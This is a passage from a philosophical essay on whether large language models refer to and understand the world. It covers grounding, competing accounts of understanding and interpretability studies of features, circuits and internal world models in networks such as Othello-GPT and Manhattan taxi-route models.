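Externalists explain how a model's words could inherit a reference from people. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether anything inside the model is about the world independently of how people interpret it. They call this the vector grounding problem, because LLMs compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, where Harnad's programs manipulated symbols. Since researchers use the word "grounding" for several different things, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds:

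| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements, such as the look of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation takes "dog" to mean |
| Epistemic | A store of information about dogs, such as a database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. The other kinds of grounding connect a representation to more representations, without explaining what makes those about dogs, for example. This is true even of sensorimotor grounding, Harnad's own solution, since something has to make a stored image an image of a dog. Relations between words have a further problem, because indefinitely many networks of words could be coherent, and coherence alone doesn't determine which one fits our world. Cojocariu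 (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

Piantadosi and Hill, whose view Millière and Buckner also discuss, don't give reference this priority. They note that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though no such machine exists. They think its meaning comes from how it relates to other concepts, and that a model can learn those relations from text. They may be right about that phrase, but a diagnosis is a claim about a particular body, and without reference nothing would make it true or false.

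In a 2026 Brains Blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for referential grounding. First, an internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. Text can provide this link. People write about preeclampsia because women have it, so patterns in the text depend, however indirectly, on the disease.

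Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire, because a representation must be capable of being wrong. The second condition therefore concerns history, as Dretske's did. Evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because of the information it carried. Certain cells in the visual cortex, for example, have the function of detecting edges because natural selection favoured them for doing so. If one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

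Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting words, so Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to post-training (which they call fine-tuning), because it also favours accurate answers. Suppose a pattern of activity in the model carries information about preeclampsia and so helps it give true answers. Fine-tuning will tend to preserve the pattern, which on this account acquires the function of tracking the disease. The LLM's training history would then determine what counts as an error, whereas for the drinks machine's coin detector the owners' purposes determined this. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone could be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps a model predict legal moves.

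It can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning selects for facts or for raters' opinions. A person who ranks two medical answers may reward the one she believes, even if it is wrong, or the one that is better written. A state in the model could then survive training because it tracks what raters accept about preeclampsia, which would make it about opinions of the disease. Training on problems with checkable answers reduces this risk, but in medicine the answers are often checked against a key that doctors wrote. Facts and opinions are especially hard to separate where raters are nearly always right.

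In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak raises the further difficulty that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that keep a machine at a steady speed, and that a person judges whether those work too. A state seems able to have content even when humans did the selecting, since breeders choose truffle hounds for their own purposes and the dogs still smell truffles. But the comparison with controllers suggests that the two conditions are rather easy to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language.

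### Cameras, tools and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that accepting images as well as text, as many current models do, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to have contact with the world. They imagine an implant that records everything people see, hear and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would link the word "dog" to countless sights and sounds of dogs, but like an LLM, it would learn only from records of people's contact with the world. They accept that it would have far more information about the world than an LLM, but regard this as a difference of degree.

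People often supply the connection between an image and a word. An image classifier trained on ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled pictures, may assign a photograph to "class 949". Chen and colleagues explain that, on a historical account, this class is about strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and their labellers meant strawberries.

The philosopher Christoph Durt denies that sensors would help at all. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, he uses "co-text" for the text surrounding a word and "context" for everything that bears on its meaning, including the situation, the speaker's purposes and the world that speakers share. The co-text usually shows whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but it may not show whether "This is a very insightful paper" is praise or sarcasm. Children grasp a good deal of context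 before they can speak, whereas an LLM, according to Durt, has only co-text. If it were given sensors and motors, it would receive their signals as more data related to other data, and synthetic signals would work just as well.

Durt's argument about sensors seems to apply equally to human brains, which also receive only nerve signals and would respond in the same way to perfect imitations of them. If human thoughts are about the world anyway, that must have something to do with where the signals normally come from and how people use them to act, and a robot could be similar in both respects. Durt could reply that things already have meaning for a child before she learns any words. But that changes the objection from the robot having only data to its lacking a life in which things matter to it.

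Coelho Mollo and Millière think that merely attaching an LLM to a robotic body to translate instructions into commands doesn't give the LLM's states any new reference. They think more recent systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, are different because they learn from images, language, bodily states and actions together. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot act successfully, and success depends on what physically happens, such as whether the gripper catches a cup, rather than on what people have written about cups.

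Tools can connect a model to particular things its training text never mentioned. The text contained nothing about the doctor's patient, so if the model's answer refers to her, it does so through the prompt, which the doctor wrote after examining her. If the model could also search the hospital's records, it might retrieve that morning's blood test, which would connect the answer to her through the laboratory as well. It is then less clear whether the content belongs to the model, to some component such as a planning module, or to the whole loop of model and tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this question and leave it open.

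They also think a model's states might represent features of the world that don't match any human concept. For example, a state might track a risk common to preeclampsia and several other disorders. The word "preeclampsia" on the screen could then refer to preeclampsia even though the state that led to it was about the shared risk.

### Referring without grasping

What a word refers to is therefore a separate question from whether the system that produces it has any grasp of the thing. Externalists use Luke's case to show how little a speaker needs in order to refer, so the fact that "Peano" refers to Peano in Luke's message doesn't establish that Luke understands who Peano was. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that an LLM could likewise refer to things in a domain where it was totally incompetent. They defend only the claim that a model's words refer, which they distinguish from the claim that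 the model itself refers to something by using them.

The history of a word can't explain why one model is better than another if both learned it from the same people. Suppose someone trains a leading LLM and a crude program on the same medical textbooks. The crude program chooses each word by counting which words most often follow the last one. Both get the word "preeclampsia" from the doctors who named and studied the disease. If reference requires only this history, the word refers to preeclampsia in the output of both, even though the crude program contradicts itself in almost every paragraph.

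A system's history may still help determine what it understands, if it understands anything. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, through many conversations. It has never met a second person called Alex, but conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. One might say that the therapist understands only the first Alex. Since this difference in history adds nothing to what the therapist can do, Chen and colleagues treat history as a requirement in addition to a system's internal model or abilities, not as an account of understanding by itself.

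Someone who has never seen a shehnai, an Indian wind instrument, learns something about it from reading that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Christopher Manning, who gave this example, concludes that language models also learn meanings from the connections between words. Durt replies that the reader learns from the description only because she already understands some of the words in it, so the example doesn't show that a system with only words could do the same.

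But Durt thinks that LLMs do more than parrot their training text. People wrote that text while living in the world, so its co-text reflects much of the context in which they wrote, and a model can use those patterns to make up for some of the context it lacks. He thinks the question is how much it can make up for. With preeclampsia it may be a lot, because doctors have written down so much of what they know about the disease. The model will make up for less of how this patient looks and sounds, which the doctor can observe but may not have typed in.

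## Accounts of understanding

A program can output a word that refers to preeclampsia without any grasp of the disease. Philosophers often say that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and many add that understanding comes in degrees. But as Chen and colleagues point out, they disagree about what grasping is, and their answers lead to different tests for a machine.

### Grasping what depends on what

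In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* (2014), Stephen Grimm discusses a boy whose house burns down. The fire chief tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire, and he believes it. Duncan Pritchard, who came up with the example, thinks that the boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, since he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Alison Hills gives a similar case in which someone learns from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms. If she can't answer when people ask her about fish, or about animals kept in better conditions, she knows the reason but doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong.

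These cases threaten the view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, that understanding why something happened is simply knowing its cause. Grimm defends the view by distinguishing two ways of knowing a cause. The boy knows it by accepting a true statement on good authority. A person can also grasp how one thing depends on another, by seeing how changes in the first would follow, or fail to follow, from changes in the second. Grimm compares this with arithmetic. Someone who trusts her calculator knows that 207 + 86 = 293, and she may also believe her teacher that this is a necessary truth. But she still hasn't seen for herself that the sum couldn't have been anything else, and accepting more statements on trust won't help. Grimm concludes that people who understand something grasp primarily a relationship in the world, rather than a statement about it.

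A model that outputs "preeclampsia can damage the liver" might therefore understand no more than the boy does. Or it might have all the relevant facts without connecting them, like a father who knows that his son has just eaten peanuts and is breaking out in hives, but doesn't realise that the peanuts caused them. To understand the disease in Grimm's sense, the model would need to register how the liver damage depends on the disease, and how a change in one would affect the other.

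James Woodward's account suggests a way to test this. According to Chen and colleagues, he thinks that what people call "seeing" connections is the ability to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" The doctor could ask her model what it would suggest if the patient had never been pregnant, and then if she were 34 instead of 32. The first change rules out preeclampsia, while the second should make no difference. A model that understands the case should answer both questions correctly, and also handle changes so unusual that nobody is likely to have written about them.

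### Abilities and compression

Hills thinks that understanding why something is so means having control of the relation between it and its reasons. Someone with this control can draw relevant distinctions and reach correct conclusions about similar cases, which the person who has no answer about fish can't do. Henk de Regt, writing about scientific understanding, emphasises making predictions and constructing models. On accounts like these, the doctor's model would have to do more than name the disease. It might have to explain the diagnosis, predict how the patient's condition will develop, and identify how a second patient differs from the first.

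In *Understanding*, Emily Sullivan argues that the abilities philosophers usually list as part of understanding, such as constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions, are the same cognitive abilities that people use in ordinary knowledge of facts. She concludes that understanding is not a practical skill like riding a bicycle. If she is right, a machine wouldn't need anything like a midwife's practical skill to understand preeclampsia.

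Systems that have some of the abilities but lack others are a harder problem for these accounts. In people the abilities usually go together, so we expect someone who explains a problem well to be good at solving it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports tests of LLMs on two engineering tasks. On one, the models often succeeded while misidentifying the reason for their success. On the other, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but couldn't fix it. Someone who holds an ability account must therefore choose which abilities are essential, or accept that a model can understand how to explain a problem without understanding how to solve it.

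Daniel Wilkenfeld treats understanding as compression, in which a short rule replaces many separate cases. One medical student might memorise a thousand case reports, while another learns a compact description of preeclampsia from which she can work out what most of the reports contain. On this account, the second student understands the disease better. To understand the disease, a machine would likewise need a compact internal state from which it could recover a lot of information about it.

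An account of understanding based on compression also has to include accuracy and the ability to use what is stored. A compressed file of a medical textbook is compact but understands nothing, and the sentence "Every pregnant woman with a headache has preeclampsia" is even shorter but false. Chen and colleagues classify Wilkenfeld's account as a hybrid because it combines a claim about what a system contains with a claim about what it can do.

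### LOOK-UP, EQUATION and a missing time

Chen and colleagues mainly divide accounts of understanding into model-based and ability-based ones. On model-based accounts, understanding depends on a system's internal properties, such as its representations or procedures, while on ability-based accounts it consists in what the system can do. Either kind of account can also require the right causal history or certain felt experiences. Grimm's view, if extended to machines, is most naturally model-based, while Hills's and de Regt's are ability-based.

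Their two programs for predicting falls show how much the choice matters. LOOK-UP, the table of measured falls, scored 83%, and EQUATION, the formula d = ½gt², scored 76%. Suppose the table has entries only for whole seconds and someone asks how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds. LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION computes ½ × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 30.6 metres.

On a model-based account, EQUATION already had the better understanding before anyone asked about 2.5 seconds. It contains the relationship between time and distance, including the fact that an object falls four times as far in twice the time. LOOK-UP contains only separate results of that relationship. Asking about 2.5 seconds, which is missing from LOOK-UP, helps an observer detect this difference.

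On an ability-based account, the verdict depends on which ability one means. LOOK-UP is ahead if the ability is doing well on the original test, but EQUATION is ahead if it includes answering questions about new times. Suppose the test had 100 questions and LOOK-UP failed only the 17 whose times weren't in its table. Replacing ten of the listed times with unlisted ones would lower LOOK-UP's score to 73%. EQUATION would then win, as long as the new questions were no harder for it than the old ones, even though neither program had changed.

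A programmer could also improve LOOK-UP by making it average the two nearest entries. Without air, an object falls 19.6 metres in two seconds and 44.1 in three, so the program would answer about 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds, 1.2 metres too far. On an ability-based account, it would deserve some credit for getting close. On a model-based account, it would contain a general rule about falling, but a wrong one, since it treats distance as increasing steadily between measurements.

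EQUATION has limits too. Its formula contains a value for gravity, but its only input is a time, so it can't be used to answer Woodward's question about what would happen if gravity were weaker. A person could put the Moon's gravity, about 1.6, into the formula and get 5 metres for 2.5 seconds. EQUATION also gives the same result for a feather as for a hammer. Someone who judges understanding by abilities might therefore say that EQUATION understands, at most, how far compact objects fall near the Earth's surface when air makes little difference.

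A defender of a model-based account might be more generous, but would have to explain why containing a correct formula counts as understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding and its vehicle. A good map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle that helps a visitor understand how the streets connect, but the map itself doesn't understand Manhattan. EQUATION's formula could likewise be a vehicle for the physicists who use it. Unlike a map, though, EQUATION uses the formula to produce answers. Chen and colleagues think this sort of effect on behaviour is important, because we might hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if she commonly misapplies it, even if researchers found the law encoded in her brain. But a pocket calculator also uses its internal rules, so producing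 answers from the right rule may still be less than understanding.

Adding a requirement of causal history makes the comparison less one-sided. If LOOK-UP's entries come from real measurements, its answers are directly connected to actual falls, including the effects of air. It might then understand those falls, though saying it understands gravity would go too far. Chen and colleagues don't specify where EQUATION came from, but its accuracy is good evidence that its formula also derives from observations. If someone had instead typed symbols at random and happened to produce the same formula, EQUATION would give the same answers but fail the requirement. Requiring felt experience doesn't separate the two programs, since presumably neither feels anything.

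### When a score is only evidence

The scientists who disagreed about the two programs treated the scores differently. A test score could be part of what it is for a system to understand something, or it could only be evidence that the system does. Similarly, high blood pressure is part of what preeclampsia is, while a headache is only evidence of it.

A benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing systems, measures performance. Performance on it can be part of what understanding is only if understanding consists at least partly in performance, as ability-based accounts claim. On a model-based account, even a perfect score is only indirect evidence that the system has the right internal properties. No score could amount to a causal history or a felt experience either.

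Even people who favour ability-based accounts of understanding rarely equate it with a test score. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers who test a model on reasoning puzzles usually draw a conclusion about its reasoning in general. The score is then a sample of a broader ability. Researchers also include questions unlike those in the training data, which would be pointless if doing well on familiar questions were enough.

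How well a test samples ability depends on who takes it. GPT-4 scored within the top 10% on the American bar exam. When a law graduate scores that high, examiners can reasonably infer that she will cope with new cases, because in people a high score tends to go with other knowledge and abilities that the exam doesn't test directly. A model with the same score may lack them. The inference is even weaker when developers train a model specifically to do well on the test, just as pupils' results are less informative when a teacher drills them on past papers.

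More evidence may not settle a dispute over whether an AI system understands something if the parties do not agree on what understanding is. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One judges by its internal representations, another by its benchmark scores, a third by its training and interactions in the world, and a fourth by whether it can feel anxious. All four could be right about the facts and still disagree about whether the system may safely prescribe medication. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing an account of understanding that suits the system's purpose, so that abilities matter most for a tool, while history and experience matter more for a companion or therapist.

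The doctor's model is a tool, so on this advice she should care mainly about what it can do. But she can accept an ability-based account of understanding and still look inside the model for evidence of understanding.

### Whether understanding must rest on truths

Physicists often explain how a block slides down a slope by first assuming that there is no friction. On a frictionless plane at 30 degrees, a block of any mass accelerates at about 4.9 metres per second squared, half the rate of a falling object. No such plane exists, yet imagining one helps students to understand real slopes. Philosophers such as Catherine Elgin conclude from such examples that understanding needn't rest entirely on truths. Their opponents, including Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa, reply that the false part of an idealisation isn't what helps. They can say that the student benefits from the truth about how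 gravity's effect on the block depends on the slope, and from ignoring a force that in some cases makes little difference.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes understanding why something is so from understanding a whole subject, and considers separately whether each requires truth. For whole subjects, some philosophers defend only a weak or moderate truth requirement. A medical student might then count as understanding preeclampsia despite a few mistaken beliefs about minor details.

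EQUATION is a problem for anyone who requires understanding to rest on truths alone. Its formula leaves out air resistance and so is false of almost every fall on Earth, while LOOK-UP might contain only accurate measurements. The requirement would then count in favour of LOOK-UP, which seems wrong. Strevens and Khalifa can avoid this result by saying that EQUATION's merit comes from the true part of its formula, the contribution of gravity.

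But their reply works better for a physicist than for EQUATION. The physicist knows that she has left out friction and can tell when it matters. EQUATION contains no information about what it leaves out, so someone else has to recognise that it shouldn't be used for feathers. If the doctor's model relies on a simplified picture of preeclampsia, the falsehoods in that picture may do no harm as long as something in the model can detect the patients the picture doesn't fit.

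### Whether understanding has to be felt

Some philosophers think a system without conscious experience couldn't fully understand certain things. One argument appeals to imagination. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth. When she sees the difference to scale, as a bowling ball next to a peppercorn, she seems to understand it more deeply, or perhaps in a way that a being without experience couldn't share.

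It is hard to say exactly what she gains. A program could calculate that the Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, and that if the Sun were the size of a bowling ball, the Earth would be about two millimetres across. If seeing the objects only helps her to make comparisons like these, she gains an ability, which a machine might have without any experience. Anyone who thinks she gains more than an ability would have to show that the experience adds something to her understanding besides what it enables her to do.

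The argument from empathy is stronger. Understanding someone's grief may require putting oneself in her place, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without experiencing something of what grief is like. Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter may know how to use the word, but she hasn't had the experience. People also tend to value expressions of empathy less once they learn that an AI system generated them. This suggests that many people think experience matters, although they could be mistaken.

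A common reply is that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether one understands. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel worried that a bad explanation could satisfy people as well as a good one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions conspiracy theorists, who may feel vividly that everything finally makes sense. De Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, likewise argues that understanding isn't transparent, meaning a person can be wrong about whether she has it.

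This reply succeeds against anyone who identifies understanding with an "aha" feeling, but it does not address the argument from empathy, which is about what grief feels like, not the feeling of having understood it. Chen and colleagues suggest a better response. Perhaps experiencing love is the only way to form an accurate internal model of it, but the model constitutes the understanding, and the experience would matter only as its cause. If so, a machine without experience could understand love only if it could acquire the model some other way, such as by learning from what people have written about being in love. Nobody has shown that text is enough for this, and it would be difficult to test because there is no accepted way of measuring experience.

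The requirement is also more plausible for some subjects than for others. An obstetrician who has never been pregnant can understand preeclampsia very well, so it would be odd to deny that a machine understands the disease merely because it has never felt ill. Never having felt fear is a better reason to deny that it understands how frightened a patient is.

### Whether the doctor can do without the concept

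Queloz and Beckmann call their argument against deflationists the reintroduction argument because they think a doctor who avoids the word "understand" will bring the concept back under another name. She can't use a mathematical description of the model to decide whether to trust its diagnosis, since the same kind of description applies whether the diagnosis is accurate or ludicrous. If the patient is unusual, she can't rely on the model's past scores either, so she has to ask about its internal workings. The argument then depends on the claim that whatever she asks about will be a mark of understanding according to a leading account.

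Each of her questions matches one of the accounts, which supports this claim. She may ask whether the diagnosis would change along with the facts that make a difference to the disease, as Woodward requires. She may ask whether the model would still succeed after irrelevant changes and on new cases, which tests for the control that Hills and de Regt describe. She may also ask whether its answers about symptoms, complications and treatment fit together, which is close to Grimm's idea of grasping connections, or whether it has found a rule behind the cases, as Wilkenfeld's account requires.

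A deflationist's best answer is that all this can be described as reliability. The doctor wants to know how often the model is right about patients like hers, and whether it would still be right if certain details were different. Both are questions about error rates, actual or hypothetical, and she can ask them without using the word "understanding". If past scores aren't enough to answer them, she can ask an engineer to examine the model's internal procedure, which doesn't require the word either.

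The example of a pocket calculator gives this answer some support. An engineer can inspect a calculator's circuit, confirm that it adds any two eight-digit numbers correctly, and then trust it with a sum that nobody has ever done. Her trust depends on something inside the calculator that stays the same from one sum to the next and matches the structure of addition. Queloz and Beckmann say the doctor must look for this kind of thing in her model. Yet the engineer doesn't seem to need to think that the calculator understands addition, and most people would deny that it does.

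Queloz and Beckmann could reply that the calculator does understand addition in a very thin sense. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing when the case at hand correctly activates internal structure that is sound for the task, and that structure controls the output. They offer this as a definition for AI models, but it is hard to see why a calculator wouldn't satisfy it. However, a concept this thin adds little to the deflationist's talk of reliable procedures, since the definition describes the relevant structure without using the word "understand".

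They have a better reply, which is that the doctor has no complete specification of preeclampsia to check a system against, as the engineer has for addition. She also can't list in advance every way in which a new patient might be unusual. She needs a general idea of what it is for a system to grasp how the disease works, so that she knows what to check when something unexpected comes up. The concept of understanding gives her that idea, but the concept of reliability on its own doesn't tell her what to check.

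Deflationists can still object that the word "understand" creates false expectations, and Chacón Sartori's results support that objection. To address this, Queloz and Beckmann propose attributing understanding only for a particular task and range of cases. With that restriction, the doctor would get almost the same advice from "the model understands this kind of case" as from "the model is reliable on this kind of case because its procedure tracks the disease".

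The reintroduction argument therefore succeeds against deflationists who think the doctor needs only a description of the calculations or a record of past scores. It is less successful against those who accept her distinctions and reject only the word "understanding". Queloz and Beckmann think these deflationists have in effect conceded, because the debate is about the distinctions and the conclusions one can draw from them. That is true of the debate about when to trust a model. But some people deny that models understand because they agree with Searle about programs or think understanding requires experience, and they can draw every distinction the doctor needs without changing their minds.

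## Evidence of understanding inside models and in their behaviour

Whether the doctor can trust her model with an unusual patient depends on whether something inside the model matches the structure of the disease. On a model-based account, such a structure would be at least part of understanding, and on an ability-based account it would be evidence of understanding. Researchers in the young field of mechanistic interpretability look for these structures. They record the numbers inside a network while it runs, try to work out what some of them stand for, and then change them to see how the output changes.

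Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, sort the field's findings into three tiers of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding of something if one internal pattern, called a feature, responds to many different descriptions of it. It has factual understanding, which they call "state-of-the-world understanding", if the connections between its features match how things are in the world. It has principled understanding if it contains a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a procedure, which gives the right answers for a whole class of cases without storing each one. A model may have principled understanding of addition but lack even conceptual understanding of some rare disease.

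### One feature for many descriptions

People refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or as the big orange bridge, in hundreds of languages. A network that predicts text will do better if it treats these descriptions alike. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active in response to many of them, and to pictures of the bridge.

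The state of one layer of a network is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a direction in that space. If one direction represents a bridge, for example, the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the network represents the bridge. Networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Because of this overlap, activating one feature also slightly activates its neighbours, and a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each state as a combination of a few items from a very long list. They then look at which texts and pictures activate each item.

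Templeton and colleagues checked that the feature was most active only for the Golden Gate Bridge, since it might have responded to famous landmarks in general. They then set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model, which normally answered that it was an AI without a body, answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affects the model's output and is not just a by-product of processing the word. It shows that the model groups descriptions of the bridge together, as a person with the concept would, but this is a modest achievement because a model could do that and still get most facts about the bridge wrong.

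### From symptoms to a disease

To represent a fact, a model needs connections between features. After "Michael Jordan plays", a model outputs "basketball" partly because training has set its weights so that activity in the Michael Jordan feature raises activity in the basketball feature. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model with such a connection has learned more than a likely string of words, because the connection works however the text describes Jordan.

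The preeclampsia case from 2025 is a more interesting test, because the prompt never named the disease. Claude 3.5 Haiku could have gone directly from the listed symptoms to "visual disturbances", if those words often follow such lists in medical writing, or it could have gone from the symptoms to the disease and then to a further symptom. To find out which, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for parts of the network, made of units called features that each tend to stand for one thing. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones and removed the millions of unimportant links. Queloz and Beckmann describe the remaining graph as showing that features for the patient's condition led to features for preeclampsia and, more weakly, to features for biliary disorders, which affect the gallbladder and bile ducts. The preeclampsia features led to "visual disturbances"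 and to the runner-up answer, protein in the urine.

When the researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's leading suggestion changed to "decreased appetite", a sign of the biliary disorders. This is hard to explain if the model was only continuing a familiar list, since the list in the prompt hadn't changed.

The result concerns only one prompt with a fairly typical set of findings, and Queloz and Beckmann accept that it justifies trust only for this type of diagnosis in this type of case. It also shows that the model connects the disease with a symptom, but not that anything in the model represents how the disease produces the symptom. A medical student who had memorised the symptoms of both disorders could reason the same way, and would change her question the same way if she forgot about preeclampsia. On Grimm's view, understanding would also require her to grasp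 how the symptoms depend on the disease.

### A rule in place of stored answers

The clearest example of principled understanding comes from a tiny network trained only to add. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained it on sums modulo 113, which work like sums on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

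The researchers found that the network used a method no one had programmed. It turns each number into an angle, so that 113 steps make a full circle and each step is about 3.19 degrees. The number 55 becomes 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes 226.2. Their sum is 401.4 degrees, or one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13. The network then gives each possible answer c a score, cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) / 113), which is always 1 for the right answer. Here a and b are the numbers to add, and k is the number of full turns in 113 steps, which is 1 in this example.

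With k = 1, however, the wrong answers 12 and 14 score 0.998, so a small error could change the answer. On a circle that turns twenty times as fast, 12 and 14 would score only 0.44, but some answers further away would score almost 1. The network therefore does the sum on five circles with different speeds and adds the scores. Only the right answer scores 1 on every circle, so its total is the highest.

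The developers had penalised large weights during training, which favours compact methods over long lists of stored answers. Nanda and colleagues switched off the circuit at different stages of training, and then switched off everything except the circuit. This showed that the circuit formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised sums. Accuracy on new sums jumped only once the penalty had removed the memorised ones. In effect, a program like LOOK-UP had turned into one like EQUATION.

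Such a rule can also appear in a general language model, not only in a network that sees only sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a shared method of addition in Llama-3.1-8B, a general model that Meta released in 2024. They gave it ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" To answer that question, the model adds 6 and 8 (August is the eighth month), gets 14, and only later converts 14 into February. Earlier work had shown that models arrange the months in a circle, which might suggest that the model would instead move six places round that circle.

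The model also uses circles for this step, but with periods that suit the decimal system: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 5, the number 14 shares a position with 4, 9 and 19. The circle with period 2 rules out 9 and 19 because they are odd, and the circle with period 20 separates 14 from 4. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that part of the layer, do most of the adding. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the others in the same part of the layer, it fell only to 86%.

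Feucht and colleagues also took the part of the model's state that held the sum in one task and copied it into another. When they copied the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to output "February", whatever the question was. Copying the state from a months question into an ordinary sum made the model output the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, counting those in which it output 114 instead of 14. This is good evidence that the model uses one procedure for several subjects, as one would hope of a system that understands addition. They didn't test subtraction, such as "four months before July", or work out how the model gets from 14 to February. They also warn that other models may add differently.

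### An Othello board and a map of Manhattan

A model may also need to keep track of a situation that changes, such as a patient's condition or a game. Chen and colleagues mention that researchers often look for a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and affects the model's behaviour. In 2023 Li and colleagues looked for one in Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello without being given the rules or shown a board. A move can turn over many of the opponent's discs, so the list doesn't directly show who holds which square. Yet nearly all the moves the network produced were legal, even after an opening that Li and colleagues had kept out of its training data.

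They then trained small programs, called probes, to read the state of each square from the network's internal numbers. The best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. But these probes were fairly complex, so a sceptic could say that the probes, not the network, had worked out the board. Nanda and colleagues weakened this objection in the same year by showing that much simpler probes succeeded when trained to detect whether each square held a disc of the player about to move or of the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Both teams also altered the stored board. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one, so it was using the stored board to choose its moves. In the last few moves of a game, though, it seemed to rely less on the stored board and more on simpler rules of thumb.

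Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) seemed to find the opposite in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Given a start, a destination and the turns so far, the networks predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues explain that this score proves little, using the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

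So Vafa and colleagues used harder tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection, for example, a network with an accurate map should allow the same onward routes after both. The networks often failed. When the researchers drew the map implied by the networks' routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks also handled detours badly. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real street map.

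Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks through the city. They could read the taxi's current position from the network's internal state with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. They also changed the stored position from one intersection to another in 200 test cases. The network's next turn was right for the new position in 93% of these cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

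Beckmann and colleagues investigated how a network with a good map could produce such a bad one, and traced the errors to the network losing track of the taxi's position. The network stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal space, so their features overlap. On long rides that are still far from their destination, the signal for the taxi's position gets weaker, and the feature for another intersection can become stronger. The network may then output a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not where the taxi is. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. With forced detours, the success rate rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the detours still failed, so the weakened signal may not be the only cause of the errors.

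Vafa and colleagues' verdict seems to hold for the networks trained on shortest routes. The two that Beckmann and colleagues examined scored only 12.7% and 17.1% on the test where the random-walk network scored 99.6%, and almost none of their detours succeeded. Shortest routes use a small selection of the possible turns, whereas random walks cover the city more evenly. The training method matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a taxi network that also learned to predict its own next internal state, and its routes implied a map closer to the real one.

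Part of the disagreement over the random-walk network is about what it means to have a map. Vafa and colleagues judge this by outputs, so a network has recovered the map only if it allows all the real routes and no others. By that standard, an accurate internal map doesn't count if the network still produces routes through buildings. Beckmann and colleagues care about the internal map because it predicts which repairs will work. Which standard someone would reasonably prefer depends on whether they need to follow the routes or fix the network. The new analysis needs an independent check, since two of its three authors also defend the view of understanding that it supports.

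### How a model adds 36 and 59

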